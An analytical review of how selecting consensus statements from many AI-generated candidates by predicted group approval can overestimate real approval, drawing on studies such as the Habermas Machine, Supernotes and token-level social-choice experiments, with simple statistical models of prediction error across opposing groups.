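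### Searching for a statement that suits the worst-off person

Nobody appears to have published a curve showing how people on opposing sides rate the winning statements as N varies. The closest experiment, in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025), replaces the people with language models. It uses the minimum rule, looking for statements that suit the least satisfied member of a group.

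Their predictor is an ordinary language model prompted with one participant's written opinion and an instruction to write text that reflects it. A statement counts as agreeable to that participant if the model assigns it a high probability under that prompt. In a toy example from the conference version, Blair and Larson (2026), one person wants solar power and another wants nuclear power. A sentence about investing in clean energy with a diverse portfolio has probability 0.56 under the first person's prompt and 0.63 under the second's. With an ending that prioritizes solar instead, the probabilities are 0.49 and 0.14, so the minimum rule picks the diverse portfolio.

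For longer statements, the experiment uses perplexity, which measures how surprising the model finds the text per token. The score of a statement is the highest perplexity for any participant, so lower is better. The candidates came from Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, and covered five questions for which real people had written opinions. Blair and Larson calculated the score once with Gemma itself and once with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B:

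| N | Worst perplexity according to Gemma | Worst perplexity according to Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.59 | 11.92 |
| 3 | 11.99 | 9.14 |
| 5 | 9.75 | 7.67 |
| 10 | 9.03 | 7.67 |
| 20 | 6.92 | 7.32 |
| 50 | 7.43 | 7.58 |

Both columns improve up to N = 20 and get slightly worse at N = 50. The worsening is poor evidence of overoptimization. If Gemma's score is the one that selection minimizes, a longer list can only improve it on average, so its rise from 6.92 to 7.43 must come from chance differences between the lists. Llama's score rises half as much. Each figure averages only 15 runs, three per question, and the results at N = 20 and N = 50 have standard deviations between 2.1 and 2.9.

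Between N = 1 and N = 50, the score fell by 60% when measured with Gemma but by only 36% when measured with Llama. Some of the improvement measured with Gemma may reflect that model's quirks, as the optimizer's curse would lead us to expect. But the two models' perplexities are not on a common scale, so the difference between the percentages does not measure the gap.

A third judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, also favored statements chosen from more candidates. It ranked the statements from six methods on behalf of each participant, and Blair and Larson recorded the worst rank each method received. The average worst rank was 5.33 for best-of-5, 4.33 for best-of-10 and 3.33 for best-of-50 (lower is again better). Within this range, statements chosen from more candidates mostly did better with judges other than the search objective. If performance peaks at all, the peak could easily be beyond 50 candidates.

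The result depended on the selection rule. A version of the Habermas Machine, which chooses by simulated voting, did no better on the perplexity score with 50 candidates (15.55) than with one (15.54). It doesn't select for that score, so there was no particular reason to expect the score to improve with more candidates.

### When the search works harder

Best-of-N chooses among complete statements. Blair and Larson also tried beam search, which optimizes the same objective more aggressively by building a statement token by token and keeping only the few most promising beginnings at each step. In their main experiment, which used Llama both to write and to score statements, beam search achieved a worst perplexity of 2.87, compared with 6.35 for best-of-4.

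Beam search's advantage over best-of-5 depended on which model judged the statements. When Gemma wrote them, beam search did better on Gemma's own score (7.84 against 9.75, where lower is better) but worse on Llama's (10.16 against 7.67). With GPT-4.1 as judge, beam search was slightly ahead, with a worst rank of 5.07 against 5.33. Of all the results on a cross-group objective, the reversal between Gemma and Llama comes closest to showing a search that exploits its predictor, but it compares two methods and doesn't measure one method as N increases.

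Widening the beam from four to eight beginnings kept at each step made the statements worse according to Gemma, Llama and GPT-4.1. This was not overoptimization, which requires the predicted score to keep improving, because Gemma's score, which the search was optimizing, worsened from 7.84 to 12.56. Blair and Larson suspect that the search discarded good statements early because their opening words scored badly.

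All of these figures depend on perplexity being a reasonable stand-in for approval. Blair and Larson checked this with 42 people who had written their opinions on abortion and rated five existing statements. The model's likelihoods correlated with the ratings, more strongly when the prompt included more of the person's opinion. Even with the full text, Blair and Larson describe the correlation as "still somewhat low". A statement can also score well without pleasing anyone, because predictable wording lowers the perplexity for every participant. A search for low perplexity may therefore find platitudes. No participant rated the generated statements, so the experiment cannot show whether this happened.

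### How many candidates does common ground need?

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) ask in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* how long the list must be if the system knows people's preferences exactly. Their standard gives each group veto power in proportion to its size. A group containing a share t of the population can block a statement if all its members prefer the same alternatives to it, and those alternatives make up more than 1 − t + ε of the language model's output. A statement's critical ε is the smallest ε at which no group can block it, and a value near 0 means good common ground. For example, if 30% of people all prefer the same 75% of the model's output to a statement, that statement's critical ε is at least 0.05.

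They prove that statements with a critical ε of at most 0.1 always make up at least a tenth of the model's output, so about 30 candidates are enough to include one with 95% probability. The number needed to also recognize such a statement grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Their algorithm, in which randomly chosen people take turns deleting their least favorite remaining statement, would need almost 11,000 candidates for the same guarantee. This is the worst case, and ordinary questions may need far fewer.

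Longer lists can also hurt a minority under some voting rules, even with perfect predictions. Chooi and colleagues imagine a language model that writes neutral summaries 99% of the time and insults a minority the rest of the time. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method selects it whenever it appears on the list. The insult has a 15% chance of appearing among 16 candidates and a 63% chance among 100. The minority's approval therefore falls as N grows, without any prediction error or gap, because the rule is working as its designers intended.

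In their experiments, ChatGPT wrote the statements and simulated the preferences of many invented personas. The selection methods used only some of the personas and statements. The veto-based algorithm reliably found statements with a small critical ε, while the Schulze method sometimes chose ones with a large critical ε. Statements that a language model wrote specifically as common ground also did well, unless the model was poorly matched to the population. The experiments used ChatGPT's simulated preferences both to select statements and to judge them, so they could not detect ChatGPT's mistakes about real people.

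## What changes when approval must cross groups?

A reward model for a generic rater makes one prediction per candidate statement, while a system that selects for approval across groups makes one per person for each candidate. The aggregation rule then determines how much each prediction error affects the candidate's score.

### How errors pass through each rule

Suppose that people like all 16 candidates equally, and that the predictor's error has a variance of 1 for each person and candidate. If the errors for different people are independent, averaging over k people divides the variance by k. The winner's mean predicted approval is then 0.79 points too high in a group of five, but 0.18 too high in a group of 100. If half of the variance instead comes from an error that is the same for everyone but differs between candidates, averaging over more people doesn't reduce that half. The average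 then has an error variance of 0.5 + 0.5/k, and the overestimate is 1.37 points in a group of five and 1.25 in a group of 100.

A system's design can cause simulated raters to share an error. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) simulates a jury of Community Notes raters by predicting how likely each one is to call a note helpful (1 point), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). If the probabilities for a rater are 50%, 30% and 20%, the expected rating is 0.65. Recording the most likely rating gives 1 for every rater with similar probabilities, so a larger jury doesn't reduce the error. De and colleagues found that this inflated the group score. They instead drew each rating at random according to its probability, which brought the simulated scores significantly closer to those from actual ratings.

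The minimum depends only on the lowest prediction. If 100 people would all rate a statement 5, and the predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the mean prediction will be close to 5 but the lowest will average 2.49. So before any selection, the predicted minimum is too low on average. Selection has the opposite effect, because it favors candidates that happen to have no very low prediction. With two people and equally good candidates, the winner's predicted minimum is on average 0.56 too low at N = 1 and 0.85 too high at N = 16. At some N in between, the two biases nearly cancel, and a designer could mistake the small average gap for accuracy.

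Under the geometric mean, a small error for someone with a predicted score of 2 changes the group score three times as much as the same error for someone with a predicted score of 6.

Ranked voting limits the effect of very large errors, since overrating a candidate by three points cannot move it above first place. But a small error can reverse the order of two close candidates, and the reversal counts as a full vote. Suppose everyone prefers one candidate to another by 0.2 points, and each prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The predictor will get the order wrong for 44% of people. A simulated majority vote will be wrong 40% of the time in a group of five and almost never in a group of 1,001. If the errors are the same for everyone, the vote will be wrong 44% of the time in a group of any size.

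The Community Notes intercept gives both sides equal weight, however many raters each has. In a simulated jury of 90 raters with a factor of +1 and ten with a factor of −1, a least-squares fit puts the note's intercept halfway between the two sides' average ratings, ignoring penalties and differences in leniency. The smaller side's ten predictions together count as much as the other 90, so independent errors make the intercept about 1.7 times as noisy as a plain average. An error shared by all 100 predictions shifts the intercept by its full amount.

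De and colleagues tested their simulated jury on posts that already had human-written notes. The jury chose the note with the best actual ratings 76% of the time when a post had two notes, 73% with three, and 49% with more than three. These rates are well above chance, but the lists were much shorter than the 100 candidates their system generates.

### Near-duplicate candidates

A language model may write many versions of the same few ideas, so the list is effectively shorter than N. If the scores of every pair of candidates have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 16 exceeds the average by about as much as the best of six unrelated candidates would. When candidates are as similar in their actual approval as in their prediction errors, selection brings less improvement and also less overestimation than it would with N unrelated candidates.

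Paraphrases do more harm if the predictor is sensitive to wording and people are not. Suppose 100 candidates consist of ten ideas, each worded in ten ways. Actual approval depends only on the idea, and each wording has its own prediction error. Actual approval and prediction error each have a variance of 1. The winner's predicted approval is about 3.3 and its actual approval about 1.3. With 100 unrelated statements, the figures would be 3.55 and 1.77. The extra wordings mostly provide more chances for an error that inflates the prediction.

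In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and co-authors give 32 as an example of how many candidate statements the Habermas Machine might generate. They report that the system prevented exact repeats but had no special mechanism to make the candidates diverse. De and colleagues encouraged variety by giving the language model different subsets of the existing notes, in different orders. A curve of results against N from one system may therefore not apply to the other.

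### A group that is hard to predict

A predictor may also be more accurate for one group than for another. Suppose there are two groups of equal weight, the rule is the mean, and the groups' actual approvals, A₁ and A₂, are independent with a variance of 1. The prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first group and 1.5 for the second. The score is

S = (A₁ + A₂ + E₁ + E₂) / 2

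and its variance is (1 + 1 + 0.25 + 2.25) / 4 = 1.125. At N = 16, the winner's score averages 1.77 × √1.125 = 1.87, so the four terms add up to about 3.75. Each term contributes in proportion to its variance. Actual approval for each group accounts for 1/4.5 of the total, or 0.83 points. The first group's error accounts for 0.21 points and the second group's for 1.87.

Both groups like the winning statement equally well, but its predicted approval is 1.04 for the first group and 2.71 for the second. Anyone who looked only at the predictions would conclude that the system was favoring the second group.

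The average also hides dissent. Each group likes the winner less than an average candidate in about 18% of questions. The system predicts this in about 15% of questions for the first group, but in fewer than 2% for the second. So when the second group likes the winner less than an average candidate, the system usually predicts that it likes the winner more.

The Bayesian remedy, which replaces the predictions with posterior means, corrects these forecasts but also changes who benefits. It shrinks the second group's scores the most, so they have less influence on the choice. Mean actual approval rises from 0.83 to 0.93, but the first group averages 1.34 and the second only 0.52, which makes this an awkward improvement for a system meant to find statements both groups like.

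### When the groups want opposite things

On a polarized question, statements that please one group tend to annoy the other. Suppose the two groups' actual approvals have a correlation of −0.6 and everything else stays the same. Low approval from one group now tends to offset high approval from the other, so the variance of their mean falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The error variance in the score is still 0.625, so the share of the score's variance that reflects actual joint approval falls from 44% (0.5 / 1.125) to 24% (0.2 / 0.825).

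| Winner at N = 16 | Independent approvals | Correlation of −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual approval in each group | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Overestimate for the first group | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Overestimate for the second group | 1.87 | 2.19 |
| Mean actual approval with a perfect predictor | 1.25 | 0.79 |

The polarized question has less common ground, and selecting by predicted approval achieves a smaller share of the possible gain. The share is about two-thirds when the groups' approvals are independent and about half when they are opposed. When approvals are opposed, the second group likes the winner less than it likes an average candidate in about 35% of questions, but the predictions show this in fewer than 3%.

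These results depend on the model, and a different pattern of errors would make them less severe. A predictor might misjudge which side a statement favors, overrating it for one group and underrating it for the other. If the two groups' errors also had a correlation of −0.6, they would partly cancel, and a third of the score's variance would reflect joint approval instead of a quarter. Errors that raise both groups' predictions would make the results more severe.

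### Are predictors less accurate for some groups?

In the example, the predictor would rank two random candidates correctly 85% of the time for the first group and 69% of the time for the second. Differences of this size occur among simulated users. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models that make separate predictions for each user. On the Personal-LLM dataset, one method, P-RLHF, was right 89.3% of the time for users with majority preferences and 70.3% for users with minority preferences. VPL scored 86.7% and 50.3%, so it did no better than chance for the minority. Zhao and colleagues think that common preferences dominate the training even when the model has information about each user. Their own training method reached 91.1% and 75.0%, a difference only slightly smaller than P-RLHF's.

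These users are artificial, however. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as archetypal people and mixes them to create more users. They never contradict themselves, and a minority among them may not resemble a political minority.

Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, during which 267 volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programs. They fine-tuned six language models on some of the volunteers' choices and demographic details, then predicted the choices of the rest. All six models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives or centrists, and did better for people with a college education than for those without. These differences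 appeared even though they had balanced the training data between the groups they were comparing, so collecting equal amounts of data from each side may not be enough to make predictions equally accurate.

Other studies find that language models predict people with moderate views most accurately. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to predict their answers in 19 new studies. The model tended to be more accurate for moderates and for people with more education or higher incomes, and it was worse at telling people apart on political questions. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) similarly reports that accuracy in predicting the average opinions of ideological groups in the United States falls towards both extremes.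 A system that tries to bridge a political divide most needs accurate predictions for people on either side of it.

The Brazilian and American results differ on which group is hardest to predict, so a designer cannot assume it will always be the same one. Prediction accuracy may depend on how people write as well as what they believe. Reward models in *Rejected Dialects* (2025) were about four percentage points less accurate on texts in African American Language than on equivalent texts in mainstream English. That study tested the effect of dialect in the texts being scored. A predictor could have similar trouble reading a participant's opinion, but this remains a conjecture.

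There is also evidence against a large disparity. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a personalized reward model tested on PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on conversations with language models. The model's accuracy was 65.2% when each type of user counted equally and 65.3% when each sample did. The number of samples per type ranged from 18 to 930, so small groups did not fare noticeably worse overall. But these groups were not opposing political camps, and 65% is below the figure for the badly predicted group in the example. Some of that shortfall may come from people's inconsistency, which no predictor could remove.

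A different reward model may leave the same people poorly represented. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the preferences of seven reward models with survey answers from 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched the public overall, but ranking the groups by how well each model matched them gave similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 overall and 0.83 for political parties. People with more extreme ideologies were among those the models tended to match least. None of the models predicted approval for individuals, so the study shows that the models share a lean but doesn't measure how large the errors in a cross-group score would be.

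### Features that raise everyone's predicted approval

Unequal accuracy makes the score misleading for one group. Some features of a text can instead raise the predictions for all groups at once.

Part of the problem is that predictions for different people are often too similar. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the predicted answers differed from people's actual answers by an average of 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1, but by only 0.175 from the answers the same language model gave without any personal information. Personal information moved the predictions towards each person's answers, but not far enough. If the model's generic answer about a statement is wrong, much of that error will remain in the prediction for everybody.

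A predictor can still do well on tests by relying on qualities that most people like. Reward models in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) chose the answer that suited a particular user 70–75% of the time without any information about that user. *Personalized RewardBench* attributes this to overlap between personal requirements and general ones, such as clear structure and constructive framing. Such polish is partly a good reason to approve of a statement. But if all the candidates are well written, a predictor that relies on polish has little basis for telling which of them represents both sides.

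*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured such preferences directly. The researchers rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list, while trying to keep everything else the same. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs of original and rewritten answers, and their majority choices were compared with those of four reward models. On average, the models disagreed with people more than half the time on vagueness and on jargon. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, more often than people did. They also strongly favored lists, but people mostly did too, so disagreement there was only about 15%.

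Adding training examples that penalized these features reduced the average disagreement only from 39.4% to 32.5%. The reward models predicted a generic rater's judgments, and the test of vagueness used questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is plainly worse. Readers of a political statement may want some vagueness. The study therefore shows that reward models can overrate vague text, but not that people would like a vague compromise less than predicted.

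Simulations can exaggerate agreement even when they start from real people's positions. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave language-model agents the initial answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in groups. In two comparisons, the simulated groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human ones. This is a reason to check simulated agreement against real people. It is weak evidence about the size of the gap between predicted and real approval in best-of-N, because a logic puzzle is very different from a political dispute and the predictor scores finished statements rather than simulating a discussion.

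### When people approve of a statement that says little

A vague statement can fail in two ways. People may like it less than predicted, or they may like it as much as predicted even though it has almost no content. Only the first failure creates a gap between predicted and actual approval. For example, "Everyone deserves to be treated fairly" might win real approval from both sides of a dispute over wages without giving any information about what wages should be. A better predictor could make the system more reliable at finding such statements.

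A simple model shows why this might get worse in larger groups. Suppose each person independently accepts any given claim with a probability of 90%, and dislikes a statement that contains a claim they reject. A statement with three claims has a 21% chance of suiting everyone in a group of five, and a statement with one claim has a 59% chance. In a group of 100, a statement with one claim has less than a 0.003% chance, so the minimum rule strongly favors statements with no claims. The mean penalizes claims less, because a claim that 10% of people reject may still please the other 90%. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes maximizing the minimum as looking for a "lowest common denominator".

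In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, Tessler and co-authors similarly warn that extending the Habermas Machine to large groups and optimizing for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements" with little substance. They do not report observing this. In the original experiments, they note, the system instead produced informative statements. But those groups had at most five members, and Tessler and co-authors caution that the result may not carry over to larger and more diverse groups.

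One proposal is to divide a large group into small ones. For example, 1,000 residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. This keeps the first step close to the group size at which the system has worked. However, the final statement would still have to suit all 1,000 residents, and every merger could remove a claim that some of them reject. If each step selects statements by predicted approval, each also adds another chance to overestimate that approval.

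Counting how many people accept a statement won't show whether it is bland, especially when the standard for acceptance is low. For instance, Bakker and colleagues counted a statement as having unanimous consent if every participant at least "somewhat" agreed with it. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for practicing consensus-building, scores quality separately from support. According to its rubric, "the wage should be fair" may have high support but low quality, while a detailed proposal may have low support but high quality.

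Designers can also limit the candidates before selection begins. De and colleagues discarded notes longer than 280 characters, excluding links, which keeps the winners from getting ever longer as the number of candidates grows. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up to the 2023 work of the same name, sets a minimum length and tells the language model to express one clear stance in detail instead of summarizing several views. That system selects a set of statements for different parts of a population, so each statement can be specific. A system that must show everyone the same statement has less room to be specific, and asking it for more substance may lower the approval that even a perfect predictor could find.

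## What happened when people rated the selected statements?

In three studies, people rated statements that a system had selected by predicted approval. None of the studies varied N, so they can't show how actual approval changes as N increases. Two compared the selected statement with an unselected one from the same language model, which shows whether selection helped. None reports both the average predicted approval and the average actual approval of the same statements, so readers have to infer the size of the gap between them. The studies aren't fully independent, because Michiel Bakker is an author of all three.

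### Best of 16 against a single statement

To train the predictor that took each participant's opinion as input, Bakker and colleagues asked people to rate six statements per question and turned the ratings into comparisons between pairs. They dropped every pair whose ratings differed by a point or less. They also dropped about a third of the participants because their ratings changed too much when they saw the same statements again. This left 10,434 comparisons.

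The predictor therefore learned from clear preferences. Best-of-N often has to choose among good candidates that a person would rate within a point of each other, and the training data contained no such pairs. On questions kept out of training, the predictor still beat simple rules such as choosing the longer statement or the one that shared the most words with the opinion. A second round of data collection added 3,795 comparisons to the first 6,639 but raised the predictor's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

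In the main test, groups rated two statements from each of four methods. One method generated 16 candidates with a fine-tuned model and selected the best by the mean rule. Another showed a single statement from the same model. The other two used the original language model, one with examples in the prompt and one without.

Selection raised agreement slightly. In a regression on the 1-to-7 ratings, its coefficient was 0.12 (p = 0.011), which multiplies the odds of a higher rating by about 1.13. Fine-tuning had a larger effect, with a coefficient of 0.40 relative to the original model with examples, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. On topics absent from the models' training, the coefficient for selection was 0.26. This is some evidence that the predictor still worked on new topics, although the difference between 0.12 and 0.26 could be due to chance.

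The results look better for selection on divisive questions, where at least one member of the group disagreed with the others beforehand:

| Method | Less divisive than the original position | Unanimous agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, best of 16 | 65.6% | 40.8% |
| Fine-tuned model, single statement | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Original model with examples | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Original model without examples | 54.6% | 33.8% |

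The first column gives a share of statements. The second gives the share of rounds in which at least one of a method's two statements won everybody's agreement. Fine-tuning improved ratings in general but did not make unanimous agreement more common. Only selection did, by about nine percentage points, and the confidence intervals for fine-tuning with and without selection overlap only slightly (35.4–46.2% and 26.8–36.9%). This is the experiment's most encouraging result for a system meant to win approval across groups.

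The modest average gain could come from a good predictor choosing among candidates with similar approval, or a poor predictor choosing among more varied ones. In the normal model, selecting the best of 16 raises actual approval by 1.77 × r × s, where r is the correlation between predicted and actual group approval and s is the standard deviation of actual approval among the candidates. A gain of 0.12 implies that r × s is about 0.07, in the units of the regression, which fits both r = 0.7 with s = 0.1 and r = 0.2 with s = 0.34. A better predictor would help a lot if the current one is poor, but very little if it is already good and the candidates are nearly alike. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, because each group saw only the winner from each list of 16.

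Some of the gain may also come from better writing, since selection raised people's ratings of quality as well as their agreement. But the statements were also tailored to participants' opinions. When the team left a participant's opinion out of the material used to write a statement, without telling the participant, agreement was 0.47 points lower among those left out than among those included, while quality ratings barely differed. This result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the tailoring came from the predictor.

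### Selecting for a different kind of welfare

If the predictor can tell who will object to which statement, selecting by the lowest predicted score should help the least satisfied person more than selecting by the mean. Bakker and colleagues tested this by selecting statements by the mean, the product (which ranks candidates like the geometric mean) and the minimum of the predicted scores. They then calculated all three measures from people's actual ratings.

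None of the rules did best on its own measure. In the only comparison whose confidence interval excluded chance, statements selected by the mean had a higher actual minimum than statements selected by the minimum.

Prediction error can produce a result like this. Suppose two people's approval varies independently among 16 candidates, with a standard deviation of 1. With a perfect predictor, the less satisfied person's approval averages 0.85 when the system selects by the minimum and 0.68 when it selects by the mean. If independent prediction errors vary as much as approval does, these averages fall to 0.35 and 0.32. The predictor still improves the outcome under both rules, but the advantage of the minimum almost disappears, and an experiment would need a great many groups to detect it.

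An accurate predictor could also produce a null result. If people in a group usually like the same statements, all three rules will tend to select the same candidate. Bakker and colleagues favor this kind of explanation. They had found that selecting by the mean already raised the lowest rating in the group, and they think this made the outcomes under different rules highly correlated.

A third possibility is that the predictor's scores were not comparable between people, since pairwise training could not ensure that they were. The minimum rule would then keep selecting statements to suit whichever participant had the lowest scores, even if someone else was less satisfied.

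Noise in individual predictions would make the winner's predicted minimum too high, while similar candidates would leave little room for selection to help. The null result doesn't distinguish between these explanations. One plausible interpretation of the null result and the gain over a single statement is that the predictor recognizes broadly agreeable statements but is much worse at identifying who will dissent. The experiment did not test this separately.

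### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. They published the results in *Science* as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

The system selects a statement by simulating an election with the Schulze method, using the ranking of candidates predicted for each participant. The team wanted a voting rule that keeps very similar candidates from splitting the vote, which protects a popular idea that appears in several versions. But the predictor can still overrate one of those versions because of its wording.

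In most sessions, a real election followed the simulated one. Participants ranked a set of statements from the system, and the same voting rule chose the winner from their rankings. High ratings for that winner are therefore weak evidence about the predictor, because the participants' own rankings had already eliminated the alternatives.

A comparison with human mediators avoids this problem. In each of 75 groups, one randomly chosen member was trained to mediate and promised a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the Habermas Machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and endorsed it more strongly, with an odds ratio of 1.36 for a higher rating. So the predictor's choice could beat a statement by a motivated amateur, but it's unclear how much the ranking of candidates contributed, because the machine's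 advantage might come mostly from the model that wrote them.

To separate those contributions, Tessler and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time to measure its effect. They tested both the predictor and the fine-tuning of the writing model, with three groups of participants who completed 1,047 rounds of deliberation. The results are in the supplement, and the article itself gives no figure for the predictor's effect. None of the experiments it describes varied the number of candidates.

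Length complicates the comparison with mediators. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, even though the team had tried several ways to get the mediators to write more. Length affected the rankings, endorsement ratings and quality ratings, but people still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for it.

If people really do rate longer statements higher, a predictor that scores them higher is accurate in that respect, and selecting longer statements raises both predicted and actual approval. A gap between the two appears when the predictor overestimates how much length raises ratings, or keeps giving longer statements higher scores past the point where people lose patience. Even if the predictor is accurate about length, a designer might object to its effect on selection if the rating is supposed to measure agreement with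 a position and people are partly rewarding effort.

Selection by majority preference could also favor statements that ignore the minority. Tessler and colleagues checked for this by using a model that turns text into numerical coordinates to place opinions and statements on a scale between the two sides of each question. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and the initial statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. The weight rose to 0.36 after participants criticized the winning statement and the system wrote new ones. This is evidence against a strong tilt towards the majority, but it measures only the position of the text. A member of the minority could still dislike a statement that represents their view in proportion.

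The critiques also raised approval. People preferred the revised winner to the original in 64–68% of cases. In a further experiment, revisions written with access to the critiques ranked higher than those written without it, even after controlling for length. A critique gives the writing model new information about what this particular group dislikes, which a longer list of candidates cannot provide.

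The researchers' fine-tuned system, built on Chinchilla, performed better at this task than a prompted version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though Gemini is newer and larger. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so the result may not hold for current models. It is still a reason to test a general-purpose model on people's ratings before using it as a predictor.

### Best of 100 fact-checking notes

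The Supernotes study ranked more candidates and had far more data. De and colleagues generated 100 notes per post with GPT-4o-mini and trained their predictor on 2.1 million Community Notes ratings. The predictor represented each rater by two numbers, the leniency and viewpoint that the Community Notes algorithm had estimated from past ratings, whereas the DeepMind predictors took a person's opinion as input. Its predictions therefore can't account for other facts about a rater, such as that someone on the left works in the industry the post is about.

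The predictor achieved an AUC of 0.85 on later ratings that the team had held back from training. This means that, given one rating that belongs to a category and one that doesn't, the predictor assigns the higher probability to the one that belongs about 85% of the time. Like a calibration test that pools many questions, this score is weak evidence of how well the predictor chooses among 100 competent notes on the same post, because the predictor can raise it by recognizing lenient raters or obviously bad notes.

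Picking the best human-written note on a post was closer to the real task. Across posts with any number of notes, the simulated jury picked the best one 70% of the time, nearly twice the rate expected from guessing. But different people wrote these notes, so they probably vary more than one model's summaries of the same material.

Recording each juror's most likely rating, which inflated group scores, produced an average error of 0.16 on human-written notes. Drawing ratings at random according to their probabilities reduced the error to 0.09.

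Random draws inflate the winning score when a system picks the highest of many scores. Suppose 100 candidates are equally good, and each of 100 simulated jurors, split evenly between the two sides, has a 50% chance of rating any candidate helpful, a 30% chance of somewhat helpful and a 20% chance of not helpful. If the draws are independent, chance alone gives the candidates' scores a standard deviation of 0.04, and the winner scores about 0.10 too high. Entering the expected rating of 0.65 for every juror would give the same average score without this noise, because a least-squares fit is linear in the ratings. A larger simulated jury would also reduce the noise. Neither change would remove errors in the predicted probabilities.

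In the study's best-known result, people chose the selected note over the highest-scoring human-written note on the same post 75.2% of the time. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because a note that combines facts from several others has an advantage even without selection. The human-written notes also had not yet gathered enough support to appear on the platform.

For that reason, De and colleagues ran a smaller follow-up in which 20 people, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, compared the selected note with a random candidate on 40 posts. They chose the selected note 61.5% of the time (confidence interval 57% to 66%). When both notes drew on the same human-written material, they chose it 59.1% of the time, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 50%. So the system seems to choose good combinations of source notes, but the evidence that it also chooses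 good wording is weaker.

The scoring stage also discarded notes with invalid links, argumentative language or too many characters, and the random candidates apparently did not go through these checks. The link check alone rejected about 8% of generated notes. Some of the preference for the selected notes may therefore come from these simple filters instead of the predictor.

A win rate of 61.5% is modest for the best of 100. If every reader judged notes by the same standard and without noise, a correlation of about 0.16 between predicted and actual approval would be enough to produce it under the normal model. Readers have different tastes, so the real correlation is probably higher. If personal taste and noise added four times as much variance to each comparison as the notes' general appeal, the correlation would be about 0.37. Both estimates assume 100 unrelated candidates and would be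 higher if some were near-duplicates.

### Predicted above 0.4, rated at 0.32

The same study, by De and colleagues, comes closest to measuring the gap between predicted scores and scores based on people's ratings. Its main experiment included a post only if the selected note had a predicted score above 0.4, the threshold for showing a note on X. The Community Notes algorithm, run on participants' ratings, gave the selected notes an average score of 0.32.

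At face value, the predictions were at least 0.08 too high on average. This is a minimum because it is calculated from 0.4, the lowest predicted score allowed. A jury that unanimously rates a note helpful produces a score of about 0.6, so the average prediction was probably between 0.4 and 0.6, and the difference between 0.08 and roughly 0.28. Several things besides selection among 100 candidates could have caused the difference.

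One possible factor is the number of ratings. The 42 participants gave 1,008 ratings, half of them to selected notes, so each of the 100 selected notes had about five. Random disagreement among five people would mostly cancel out over 100 notes. The algorithm's penalty on large intercepts would not, because it pulls every note's score towards zero, and more strongly when the note has few ratings. The team scored the simulated juries with an ordinary least-squares fit, which may not have included the same penalty.

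Later data from X suggest that this effect could be large. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, scored a set of notes using all their ratings, about 37 per note. They then rescored the notes on some of the posts, using only ratings from people who had rated every note on the same post, which left about eight ratings per note. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.21 for notes by a language model and from 0.24 to 0.18 for notes by people. Li and Bakker attribute the lower scores to the smaller number of ratings. The comparison is rough because the second scoring covered only some of the posts, but a drop of 0.04 to 0.06 would account for much of the 0.08.

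The raters also differed. The simulated jury came from people who had chosen to contribute to Community Notes, whereas the participants were recruited and paid to rate the notes they were shown. To place participants on the algorithm's scale, the researchers had to estimate each person's leniency and viewpoint from about 22 ratings, including ten of deliberately polarizing notes. If participants rated all the notes generously, the algorithm could attribute this to leniency and score the notes lower.

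Choosing posts by predicted score added a second round of selection. Suppose the winning notes' predicted scores averaged 0.38 across all posts, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and half of that variance was error. Keeping only posts whose winning note had a predicted score above 0.4 would raise the average prediction to about 0.46, and half of the increase, roughly 0.04, would be error. This would happen even if the system had generated only one candidate per post. The experiment also required the selected note's predicted score to exceed that of the best human-written note, which could add to the effect.

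Finally, there is no matching figure for random candidates. If the same participants had rated random candidates on the same posts, and those notes had also scored 0.08 below their predictions, the cause would be a general mismatch between the jury and the participants. A larger shortfall for the selected notes than for the random ones would point to selection among candidates. Without that comparison, the result is consistent with a substantial best-of-N effect or with no effect.

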